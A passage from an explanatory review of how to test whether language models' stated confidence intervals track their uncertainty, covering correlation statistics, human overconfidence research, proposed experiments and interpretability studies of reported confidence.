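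On a fourth property, solubility in water, the correlations were higher, at about 0.4 to 0.6. The models had memorised many of the published values, so the test partly measured whether a model could tell a remembered value from an estimate. Even so, the models didn't adjust their stated standard deviations enough. Sonnet 5.5's typical error was 0.42 times its stated standard deviation on molecules whose values at least one model had recalled, and 1.27 times on the rest.

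Even a forecaster that knew its own uncertainty perfectly would not get a correlation close to 1, because someone who is very unsure can still be right by luck. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) simulated errors from normal distributions with known standard deviations. When the largest standard deviation was three times the smallest, the rank correlation between standard deviation and error was 0.31. Over a much wider range of standard deviations, it was 0.55. Busch and colleagues call a correlation of this size weak, but 0.3 may be about as good as possible if a model's widths don't vary much.

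Rasmussen and colleagues suggest calculating the rank correlation to expect in each case if the stated uncertainties were correct. The tester draws a random error for each question from its stated uncertainty, computes the rank correlation between the uncertainties and the error sizes, and averages the result over about 1,000 repeats. For one set of chemistry predictions, this reference value was about 0.19, and the actual correlation was clearly lower, at 0.11. A correlation above the reference can also indicate a problem, since the model may rank its answers correctly by uncertainty but vary its widths too little.

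The reference depends on the assumed shape of the errors. In *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, Pernot (2024) found it too sensitive to this assumption to serve as a pass mark when the shape is unknown. He recommends repeating the simulation with a distribution that produces more large errors, and not using the reference for validation if the result changes by more than chance would explain. The reference is still a useful reminder not to expect a correlation of 1.

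For intervals from a language model, a sound test would go as follows:

- Choose many questions of one type, such as average body weight in different groups, and request the same confidence level for all of them.
- Ask for the model's best estimate in a separate conversation, so that the width of the interval can't affect it.
- Compute the rank correlation between log width and log error, where error is the distance from the best estimate to the true value.
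- Sort the intervals by width and compare the hit rates of the narrowest and widest thirds.

If the answers differ greatly in size, as company revenues do, the tester should use ratios, measuring width as the upper bound divided by the lower, and error as the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. Otherwise a model that always gave plus or minus 20% would have its widest intervals and largest errors on the biggest companies. With ratios, its widths would all be the same. Taking logarithms makes the results easier to plot but doesn't change the ranks.

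The rank correlation would stay the same if every interval were a tenth as wide, so the hit rates are needed too. The next table lists a hypothetical model's 80% intervals for the average weight, in kilograms, of each of nine groups, from narrowest to widest.

| Group | Interval | Width | Separate best estimate | True value | Error | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 to 85 | 4 | 83 | 83.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
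| B | 76 to 81 | 5 | 78 | 80.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| C | 87 to 93 | 6 | 90 | 88.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| D | 70 to 77 | 7 | 74 | 75.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
| E | 89 to 97 | 8 | 93 | 92.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| F | 78 to 87 | 9 | 82 | 87.7 | 5.7 | No |
| G | 93 to 103 | 10 | 98 | 103.9 | 5.9 | No |
| H | 65 to 76 | 11 | 70 | 77.4 | 7.4 | No |
| I | 84 to 96 | 12 | 91 | 87.5 | 3.5 | Yes |

To get the rank correlation, the tester ranks the widths and the errors from 1 to 9 and squares the difference between the two ranks for each group. The squares add up to 38, and the correlation is

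1 − 6 × 38 / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 0.68

The model's intervals therefore tend to be wider when its estimates are worse, but they don't widen enough. All three of the narrowest intervals contain the true value, but only one of the three widest does. From the narrowest third to the widest, the average width rises from 5 to 11 kilograms, a factor of 2.2, while the average error rises from 1.3 to 5.6 kilograms, a factor of 4.3. For width to grow in proportion to error, the widest intervals would have to be about twice as wide as they are.

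The opposite pattern, with more misses among the narrow intervals, would suggest that the widths vary more than the model's knowledge justifies, perhaps even at random. If both thirds had the same hit rate, well below 80%, the model would be adjusting properly to difficulty but making every interval too narrow.

Nine questions are far too few to test this properly. With 600 questions, the rank correlation would be uncertain by about 0.08 either way, and a hit rate near 80% in each third of the questions would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

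## Telling a failure to understand confidence from a failure to follow the instruction

Bahaj and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini gave wider intervals on harder questions, but not when asked for 95% confidence instead of 60%. They suggested that the models either have a "lack of understanding of the concept of confidence" or can't adjust their confidence when a prompt tells them to.

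The researchers give two explanations for the flat interval widths and don't choose between them. In their analysis and an appendix, they blame an inability to adjust on instruction. In their conclusion, they write that the flat widths indicate "a lack of understanding of internal confidence". A better prompt might be enough for a model that has the concept but doesn't apply it, whereas a model that lacks the concept would probably need more training.

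### Why width that follows difficulty doesn't settle it

The models gave wider intervals on the sets of questions where they did worse. One could argue from this that they represent their own uncertainty, and so have some understanding of confidence. On this argument, the width didn't change with the requested confidence level because the models failed to follow the instruction.

The comparison between question sets is weak evidence that the models can tell which questions are harder, because the sets differ in other ways that affect the measure of width. Even if the models can tell, that is a different ability from understanding what a confidence percentage means. A child may say "I don't know" to hard questions and answer easy ones at once without knowing that a 95% range should be wider than a 60% range.

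The prompt also included an instruction to set the bounds further apart the more unsure the models were, so they may have widened their intervals on harder questions because they were following it. If so, they followed one instruction about width and ignored another in the same prompt, which doesn't look like a general inability to adjust on instruction. The instruction they followed was in plain words, and the one they ignored depended on a percentage, which if anything suggests a problem with the percentage. Repeating the test without the instruction about being unsure would show whether the models widen their intervals on hard questions unprompted.

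### Other reasons why width might not change

At least five explanations are worth separating, because "failure to follow instructions" covers several different faults, and some explanations involve neither that nor a lack of understanding. More than one could be true of the same model.

The model may not understand what a confidence level is. "95%" and "60%" appear many times in its training data, but it may not have learned that the higher number calls for a wider interval.

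Alternatively, the model may understand what confidence means but not apply this when it produces a range. It could correctly explain why a 95% interval should be wider than a 60% one, yet still produce its ranges by a routine, such as taking its best guess plus or minus 10%.

Another possibility is that the model has no access to the spread of its own beliefs. This would better explain intervals of the wrong size than intervals that never change. The model may know how much wider a 95% interval should be than a 60% one but have no standard deviation to apply this to. It could still make one up and widen its intervals as the level rises. The widths would stay flat only if it treated its uncertainty as zero, which would make every width zero. The models that Bahaj and colleagues tested gave intervals with average relative widths from about 0.2 to nearly 0.7, so they weren't treating their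 uncertainty as zero.

Epstein and colleagues suggest in an appendix how a model could lose access to its own uncertainty. Take their question about the force on a served tennis ball. Suppose that in half its replies a model assumes a contact time that gives about 600 newtons, and in the other half one that gives about 2,000. Across many replies the model is very unsure. Within any one reply it has already chosen a contact time, so a range of 550 to 650 seems reasonable. They measure the loss as

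*H*(answer given the question) − average *H*(answer given the question and the reasoning)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible answers are. In the tennis example the difference is one bit, the information in a coin flip. The difference can't be negative, because learning the reasoning can't make the answer less predictable on average. How large it is for real models is an open matter, since they define this quantity without measuring it.

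This makes it unclear what counts as the model's belief. They note in a footnote that one could defend each narrow interval as an honest report of a belief that was narrow in that particular reply. They therefore require the belief to include what the model would say in its other replies. Without some such requirement, "the spread of the model's beliefs" has no fixed meaning.

The model may also tend to give narrow, informative ranges rather than wider ones that are more likely to contain the answer. This explanation comes from research on people. Finally, the lack of widening may be an artefact of the pooled correlation or of the faulty formula in the printed prompt. An artefact is more plausible for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose average relative widths hardly varied.

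### What people do when asked for 90%

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people, but they could ask participants how sure they felt. Langnickel and Zeisberger point out that the usual interval test assumes people adopt the confidence level they are given. Their participants didn't, and their confidence varied widely from person to person. When the researchers compared hit rates with the confidence participants felt, they found only moderate overconfidence.

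In experiments by Teigen and Jørgensen, people had only modest confidence in their own "90%" intervals, and their hit rates were lower still. The shortfall from 90% therefore has two parts. If someone gives 90% intervals, feels 50% sure of them and is right 40% of the time, 40 points of the shortfall come from not producing the interval requested and 10 from being too sure. People like this have a usable sense of their uncertainty but don't use it to set the bounds.

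In the same experiments, people gave wider intervals when the researchers changed the question to ask for "improbable" upper and lower values, or to ask separately what the quantity was likely to be more than and less than. In other experiments, economists reduced measured overconfidence by about 65% by offering money and asking for frequencies, such as how many of a set of intervals were right. That figure combines both changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the money. The economists concluded that people strongly dislike giving broad intervals because, in social life, a broad answer is accurate but not informative.

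The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern have turned this idea into a theory of guessing. They argue that people asked for a range give a guess that balances the chance of being right against how much the guess rules out. In their model, the value of a guess is

*P* × *J*^*r*

where *P* is the probability that the guess is true, *r* is the share of possible answers it rules out, and *J* is how much the person cares about being informative. Suppose the possible answers for the population of the United Kingdom are ten bands of 10 million people each. "60 to 80 million" rules out eight of the ten bands, and "50 to 100 million" rules out five. If someone gives the narrow range a 60% chance and the wide one a 95% chance, the narrow range is the better guess whenever *J* is above about 4.6.

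This formula doesn't include the requested confidence level, so someone who guesses this way will give the same range whether the tester asks for 60% or 95%, and will admit afterwards to being only 60% sure of it. The theory also explains why people do better when asked for the two bounds separately. If the tester asks "What number are you 95% sure is too low?", 50 million is as specific an answer as 60 million, so people gain nothing by moving the bound inward.

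One objection is that this explains why people habitually give narrow ranges, but not why they still do so when asked for a 90% interval. "Between 5 and 8" is a useless answer to a friend who asks when you'll arrive for dinner, but a study participant who is specifically asked for a 90% interval only has to widen the range. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people are misunderstanding the question, and that they don't yet have a theory of when a sensible person should stop guessing and give a true 90% interval.

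Another objection is that if people understood the request and were paid for good calibration, they would be making a plain mistake by keeping their ranges narrow. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that most studies don't pay people in a suitable way. For instance, paying for a 90% hit rate rewards a person who gives nine uselessly wide intervals and one that is certain to miss. Paying by the interval score would largely avoid this problem and test the theory more fairly.

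It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. A model has no social reason to avoid wide ranges, but it could have picked up the habit from training text in which people give informative guesses. Developers also often train models further on human ratings, which may favour specific answers. The human results are most useful as a source of tests, since they show that someone can fail to widen an interval and still judge sensibly how likely it is to be right.

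### Five tests

The tester can tell the model that a quantity is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, then ask for the central range that contains it with 60% or 95% probability. The right answers are 100 plus or minus 12.6 and 100 plus or minus 29.4. The model needs no access to its own beliefs to answer, and a preference for informative answers shouldn't matter, because any range narrower than the right one is wrong. Many IQ tests use this mean and standard deviation, so the model may remember the answers. A mean of 43 and a standard deviation of 7 would be safer, with right answers of 43 plus or minus 5.9 and 43 plus or minus 13.7.

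In *What Are the Odds?*, Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test. They gave three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, the parameters of distributions from twelve families, and asked for the percentile of a value or the probability that a draw falls between two values. They did not ask for ranges at a chosen level.

On average, GPT-3.5-turbo's percentiles were off by 25.7 points, only slightly better than the error of about 27 from answering "50" every time. Its probabilities for a range were off by 32.7 points, worse than the 25 from always answering 50%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Ultra were off by 21.0 and 19.4 points on the same task. But the twelve distribution families include several that few people could handle without a computer. The normal distribution was much easier, with an average percentile error of 2.3 points, apparently for Gemini.

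A second experiment is more favourable to GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the two models that Bahaj and colleagues tested. Paruchuri and colleagues asked it for percentiles in real data on health, finance and climate. Its average error fell from 20–26 points to 7–8 when the prompt supplied a mean and standard deviation and told it to assume a normal distribution. The model could therefore use a standard deviation to some extent, which counts against a complete lack of the concept, though turning a value into a percentile is a different task from turning "95%" into two bounds.

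Current models should find the exercise easy, so a failure would be much more informative than a pass. A pass would show only that a model can do a textbook calculation, and the model might still treat its own uncertainty differently.

One test is to ask a model about its own interval without the confidence label. Suppose it gives 84 to 88 kilograms for an average body weight at both 60% and 95% confidence. In a new conversation, the tester asks for the probability that the average lies between 84 and 88, without mentioning where the range came from. If the model says 60%, it resembles people who labeled their intervals "90%" but were much less confident in them. The tester should also ask about narrower and wider ranges, such as 85 to 87 and 80 to 92. A model that understands confidence at all should give the wider range a higher probability.

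Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own, so the prompt should present the range as the user's. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that the prompt affects how well a model's probabilities for related events fit together, even when the events stay the same, and that averaging several replies helps only modestly. A single inconsistent pair of probabilities is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand confidence.

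The reported number may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that reported confidence was substantially better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than at predicting whether the answer was correct. Confidence calculated from the model's output probabilities showed no comparable difference. The tester should therefore check the returned probabilities against hit rates before treating them as the model's actual beliefs.

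As an extra check, the tester can put a false label on the range. If the tester gives 84 to 88 back to the model as "a 95% interval" in one conversation and "a 60% interval" in another, a model that merely repeats the label will report 95% and 60% for the same range.

After the model gives a 60% interval, the tester can ask it to revise that to a 95% interval in the same conversation. The request should name the level without saying whether to widen or narrow the interval, because "Make it wider" would test only whether the model follows instructions. Half the trials should go from 95% to 60% instead. A model that connects the level with the width will narrow its interval in these trials, while a model that widens its interval whenever it is asked again, perhaps because it takes the repeated question as a sign of doubt, will widen it in these trials too.

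A tester can ask for both confidence levels in the same prompt. If the intervals widen there but not when each level is requested in a separate conversation, that is the clearest sign that the model has the concept of confidence but doesn't use it. The result is also compatible with a preference for informative ranges, because asking for both levels at once makes it obvious that the tester wants two different widths.

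The tester can compare the model's stated intervals with the spread of its repeated answers. The tester asks for a single best estimate in 50 separate conversations, for example, and finds the range that holds the middle 95% of the replies. If the range is wider on questions where the model's errors are larger, the model's output contains information about its uncertainty. If its stated 95% intervals don't follow the same pattern, the model isn't using that information. The spread depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much replies vary, so the tester should compare questions at a fixed temperature and give little weight to the range's absolute width. A narrow range also doesn't show that the model is right, because the replies can agree with one another and all be wrong.

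Epstein and colleagues describe a sampling method of this kind but left it out of their experiments because of the cost. The nearest substitute is their set of ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's output probabilities, which contained the true value far more often than the intervals the model wrote. This result doesn't show whether the model has a concept of confidence but doesn't use it, lacks access to its own uncertainty, or favors informative ranges, because it is consistent with all three.

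The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model whose intervals seem not to change with the requested confidence level in an ordinary test. The last row describes a model that gives a stock range and labels it with whatever percentage the prompt contains.

| | Supplied distribution | Own interval, label removed | Asked for 95% after 60% | Both levels side by side | Spread of repeated answers |
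|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept of the level | Wrong or unchanged widths | Probability doesn't rise with width | No consistent widening | No consistent order | No prediction |
| Concept not used for ranges | ±12.6 and ±29.4 | Similar for both intervals, well below 95% | Widens | Wider at 95% | Follows errors; stated widths may not |
| No access to own spread | ±12.6 and ±29.4 | Rises with width, but is a poor guide to which intervals hit | Widens by a stock factor | Wider by a stock factor | Follows errors better than stated widths do |
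| Preference for informative ranges | ±12.6 and ±29.4 | Similar for both intervals, well below 95% | Widens | Wider at 95% | Stated widths follow it but are too narrow |
| Artefact of measurement | ±12.6 and ±29.4 | Higher for the 95% interval | Widens | Wider, as in separate conversations | Stated widths follow it and grow with the level |
| Repeats the label | Same range twice | Stock figure; 95% only if the label is shown | Same range, new label | Same range, two labels | No prediction |

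An unused concept and a preference for informative ranges are hard to tell apart, because their rows differ only in the last column. A further test would replace the percentage with a penalty. The tester tells the model that its score is the width of its range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true answer, and that a lower score is better. Under the interval score formula, a multiplier of 40 corresponds to a 95% interval and a multiplier of 5 to a 60% interval, so the tester can ask for either without stating a percentage. If the model avoids wide ranges because they are uninformative, the penalty gives it a reason to widen them, and its ranges should be wider with the larger multiplier. A model that runs on a fixed routine would give the same range for both.

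The results will often be mixed. A model might give correct intervals when it is given the distribution, but widen its intervals too little when asked for several confidence levels together. When shown its own intervals again and asked how likely each is to contain the answer, it might give probabilities that rise with width but are always too high. These results would be more useful than a verdict on whether the model "understands" confidence, because each partial failure suggests a different correction.

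These tests apply to newer models too. The models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at more than one confidence level did widen their intervals when asked for more confidence, so they can't lack the concept altogether. For them, the open question is why the hit rate falls further below the requested level as that level rises, and the tests would help explain this.

### What researchers have found inside the models

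Researchers can also look for uncertainty in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to predict some quantity from the activations. If a probe can predict how unsure a model is, the activations contain that information, even if the model's written answer doesn't reflect it.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) is the most relevant work on numbers. They gave Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then trained a probe to predict the distribution of those samples from the model's activations at the end of the series, before it had written any digits. The probe had one part for the order of magnitude and another for the value at that scale,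 because numbers of very different sizes are hard to learn together.

To predict a percentile, such as the value that 97.5% of samples fall below, they penalised errors unequally. For a sample *y*, a predicted percentile value *q* and a target share τ, the penalty is

the larger of τ × (*y* − *q*) and (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*)

At τ = 0.975, the loss penalizes a prediction that is one unit too low 39 times as much as one that is one unit too high, which pushes the prediction up until only 2.5% of samples lie above it.

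The probe worked well on artificial data, where its 50% ranges contained 48% to 53% of the model's samples, its 90% ranges about 91%, and its 95% ranges 95% to 96%. On types of real data absent from its training data, its 90% ranges contained 82% of the samples, and only 68% when the researchers trained it on artificial data alone.

The probe's success is good evidence that the model represents the spread of its own answers, at least for this task. But Piskorz and colleagues counted how many of the model's samples fell in the predicted range, not how many true values did, so the probe could predict the spread well even if that spread was far too narrow for the true values. The uncertainty also came largely from noise in the prompt, and uncertainty about a fact the model learned poorly in training may work differently. The result also doesn't show that the model can use the same information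 when it writes the two bounds of an interval.

Research on reported confidence also changes the activations and measures the effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the researchers work. They asked whether the model computes its confidence only on request or has already computed it by the time it finishes answering. In one experiment, they copied the activations from the line break just after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence answer. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers had no such effect.

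The line break comes before the model has to report a number, and the effects there also appeared in earlier layers of the network. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates its answer as it writes it, stores the result and retrieves it later. The stored signal also predicted differences in reported confidence that the probabilities of the answer's words did not, so it reflects more than how fluently the answer came out. When the researchers scrambled the answer and then restored the signal, only part of the original confidence came back, so other routes probably contribute to the reported confidence.

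For intervals, it may matter most when the model evaluates its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on confidence. If a model evaluates an answer only after producing it, the evaluation comes too late to help it choose an interval's bounds, but the model might still judge the interval quite well afterwards. It would then look like a model that has the concept of confidence but doesn't use it when choosing bounds, and asking it about an interval it has returned would reveal this. This is only a suggestion, because the experiments used short answers to questions, not ranges.

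### A signal the model doesn't report

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have good information about their accuracy but fail to put it into words. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would report. Both worked, but their directions in activation space were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. The researchers take this to mean that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it reports.

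Two probes can have directions at right angles and still make almost the same predictions. This happens when two activations nearly always rise and fall together and each probe uses only one of them. Showing that the two signals are separate therefore requires comparing the probes' predictions, not their directions. Another measure in the same study, based on the difference between high and low cases, gave a cosine of 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem, so the relation evidently depends on the method and the prompt.

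Miao and Ungar's steering experiments are more convincing. They asked the same questions under eleven prompts that called for different degrees of confidence, and used the results to find confidence directions in the model's activations. Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations moved its average reported confidence on mathematics questions from 18% to 86%. Prompts can therefore change how confident a model says it is through a mechanism that need not involve how likely it is to be right. A model could obey an instruction about confidence in this way without its answers becoming more informative.

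In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models that raise reported confidence. They took wrong answers a model had given with high confidence, replaced them with the true answers, and traced which components responded. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components accounted for most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high confidence values over low ones.

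Adjusting the ten most important components greatly reduced calibration error (ECE), for example from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama 3.2 3B on one set of factual questions. The model's Brier score after this change was 0.161, almost exactly what a model with 20% accuracy would get by always reporting 20% confidence. The adjustment replaced the components' activations with an average, so it may have removed the overconfidence by making the reports nearly constant. A gentler adjustment gave a somewhat better Brier score of 0.146. Zhao and colleagues stress that their measure represents the confidence a model reports, not its actual uncertainty.

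The best way to judge whether a model has useful information that it fails to report is by discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right forecasts from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's reported confidence with a probe. The probe had about half the calibration error, 0.044 against 0.093, but it discriminated no better than the model's own reports, with almost identical AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Its calibration error was lower because it had learned from known outcomes what hit rate to expect. A tester could get a similar improvement by relabelling the reports, for example by replacing "93%" with 70%, the rate at which those forecasts were right.

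The small Gemma model that Cacioli retrained is different because, before retraining, its activations contained information that its reported confidence left out. The reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, while a measure based on the probabilities of the first word of its reply reached 0.701 and the best probe reached 0.837. No relabelling of the reports could close that gap. Cacioli also gives an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers, but that figure counts how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key, so it can't show how much a model could learn from the spread of its own replies.

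### What this can say about understanding

A successful probe shows that a simple program can extract information about uncertainty from the model's activations, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned something easier, such as which topics the model usually gets wrong. Changing the activations gives stronger evidence, because it can show that a signal affects what the model writes. Even then, a signal that raises and lowers reported confidence could reflect a general tone of certainty, with no connection to the model's intervals or how often they contain the truth.

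Finding the requested confidence level with a probe would be almost no evidence that a model understands it, because the percentage is in the prompt and is probably in the activations of any model, including one that ignores it. A more useful experiment would start with a model that gives wider intervals for the higher of two confidence levels when both are requested together, but not when they are requested in separate conversations. Researchers could copy activations from the combined request into a request for 95% alone, just before the model writes its bounds. If the intervals widened by about the right amount on many different questions, the model would already have been able to adjust them, but the request for 95% alone had failed to trigger that ability. If the intervals didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have copied the wrong activations.

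Some philosophers would say that a model could pass all these tests and still not understand confidence, because they think understanding takes more than the right abilities and internal causes. Measurements of width and activations can show whether the model links a higher confidence level to a wider range, whether it does so unprompted, and whether the range reflects the information it has about the quantity, but they can't settle that philosophical disagreement.
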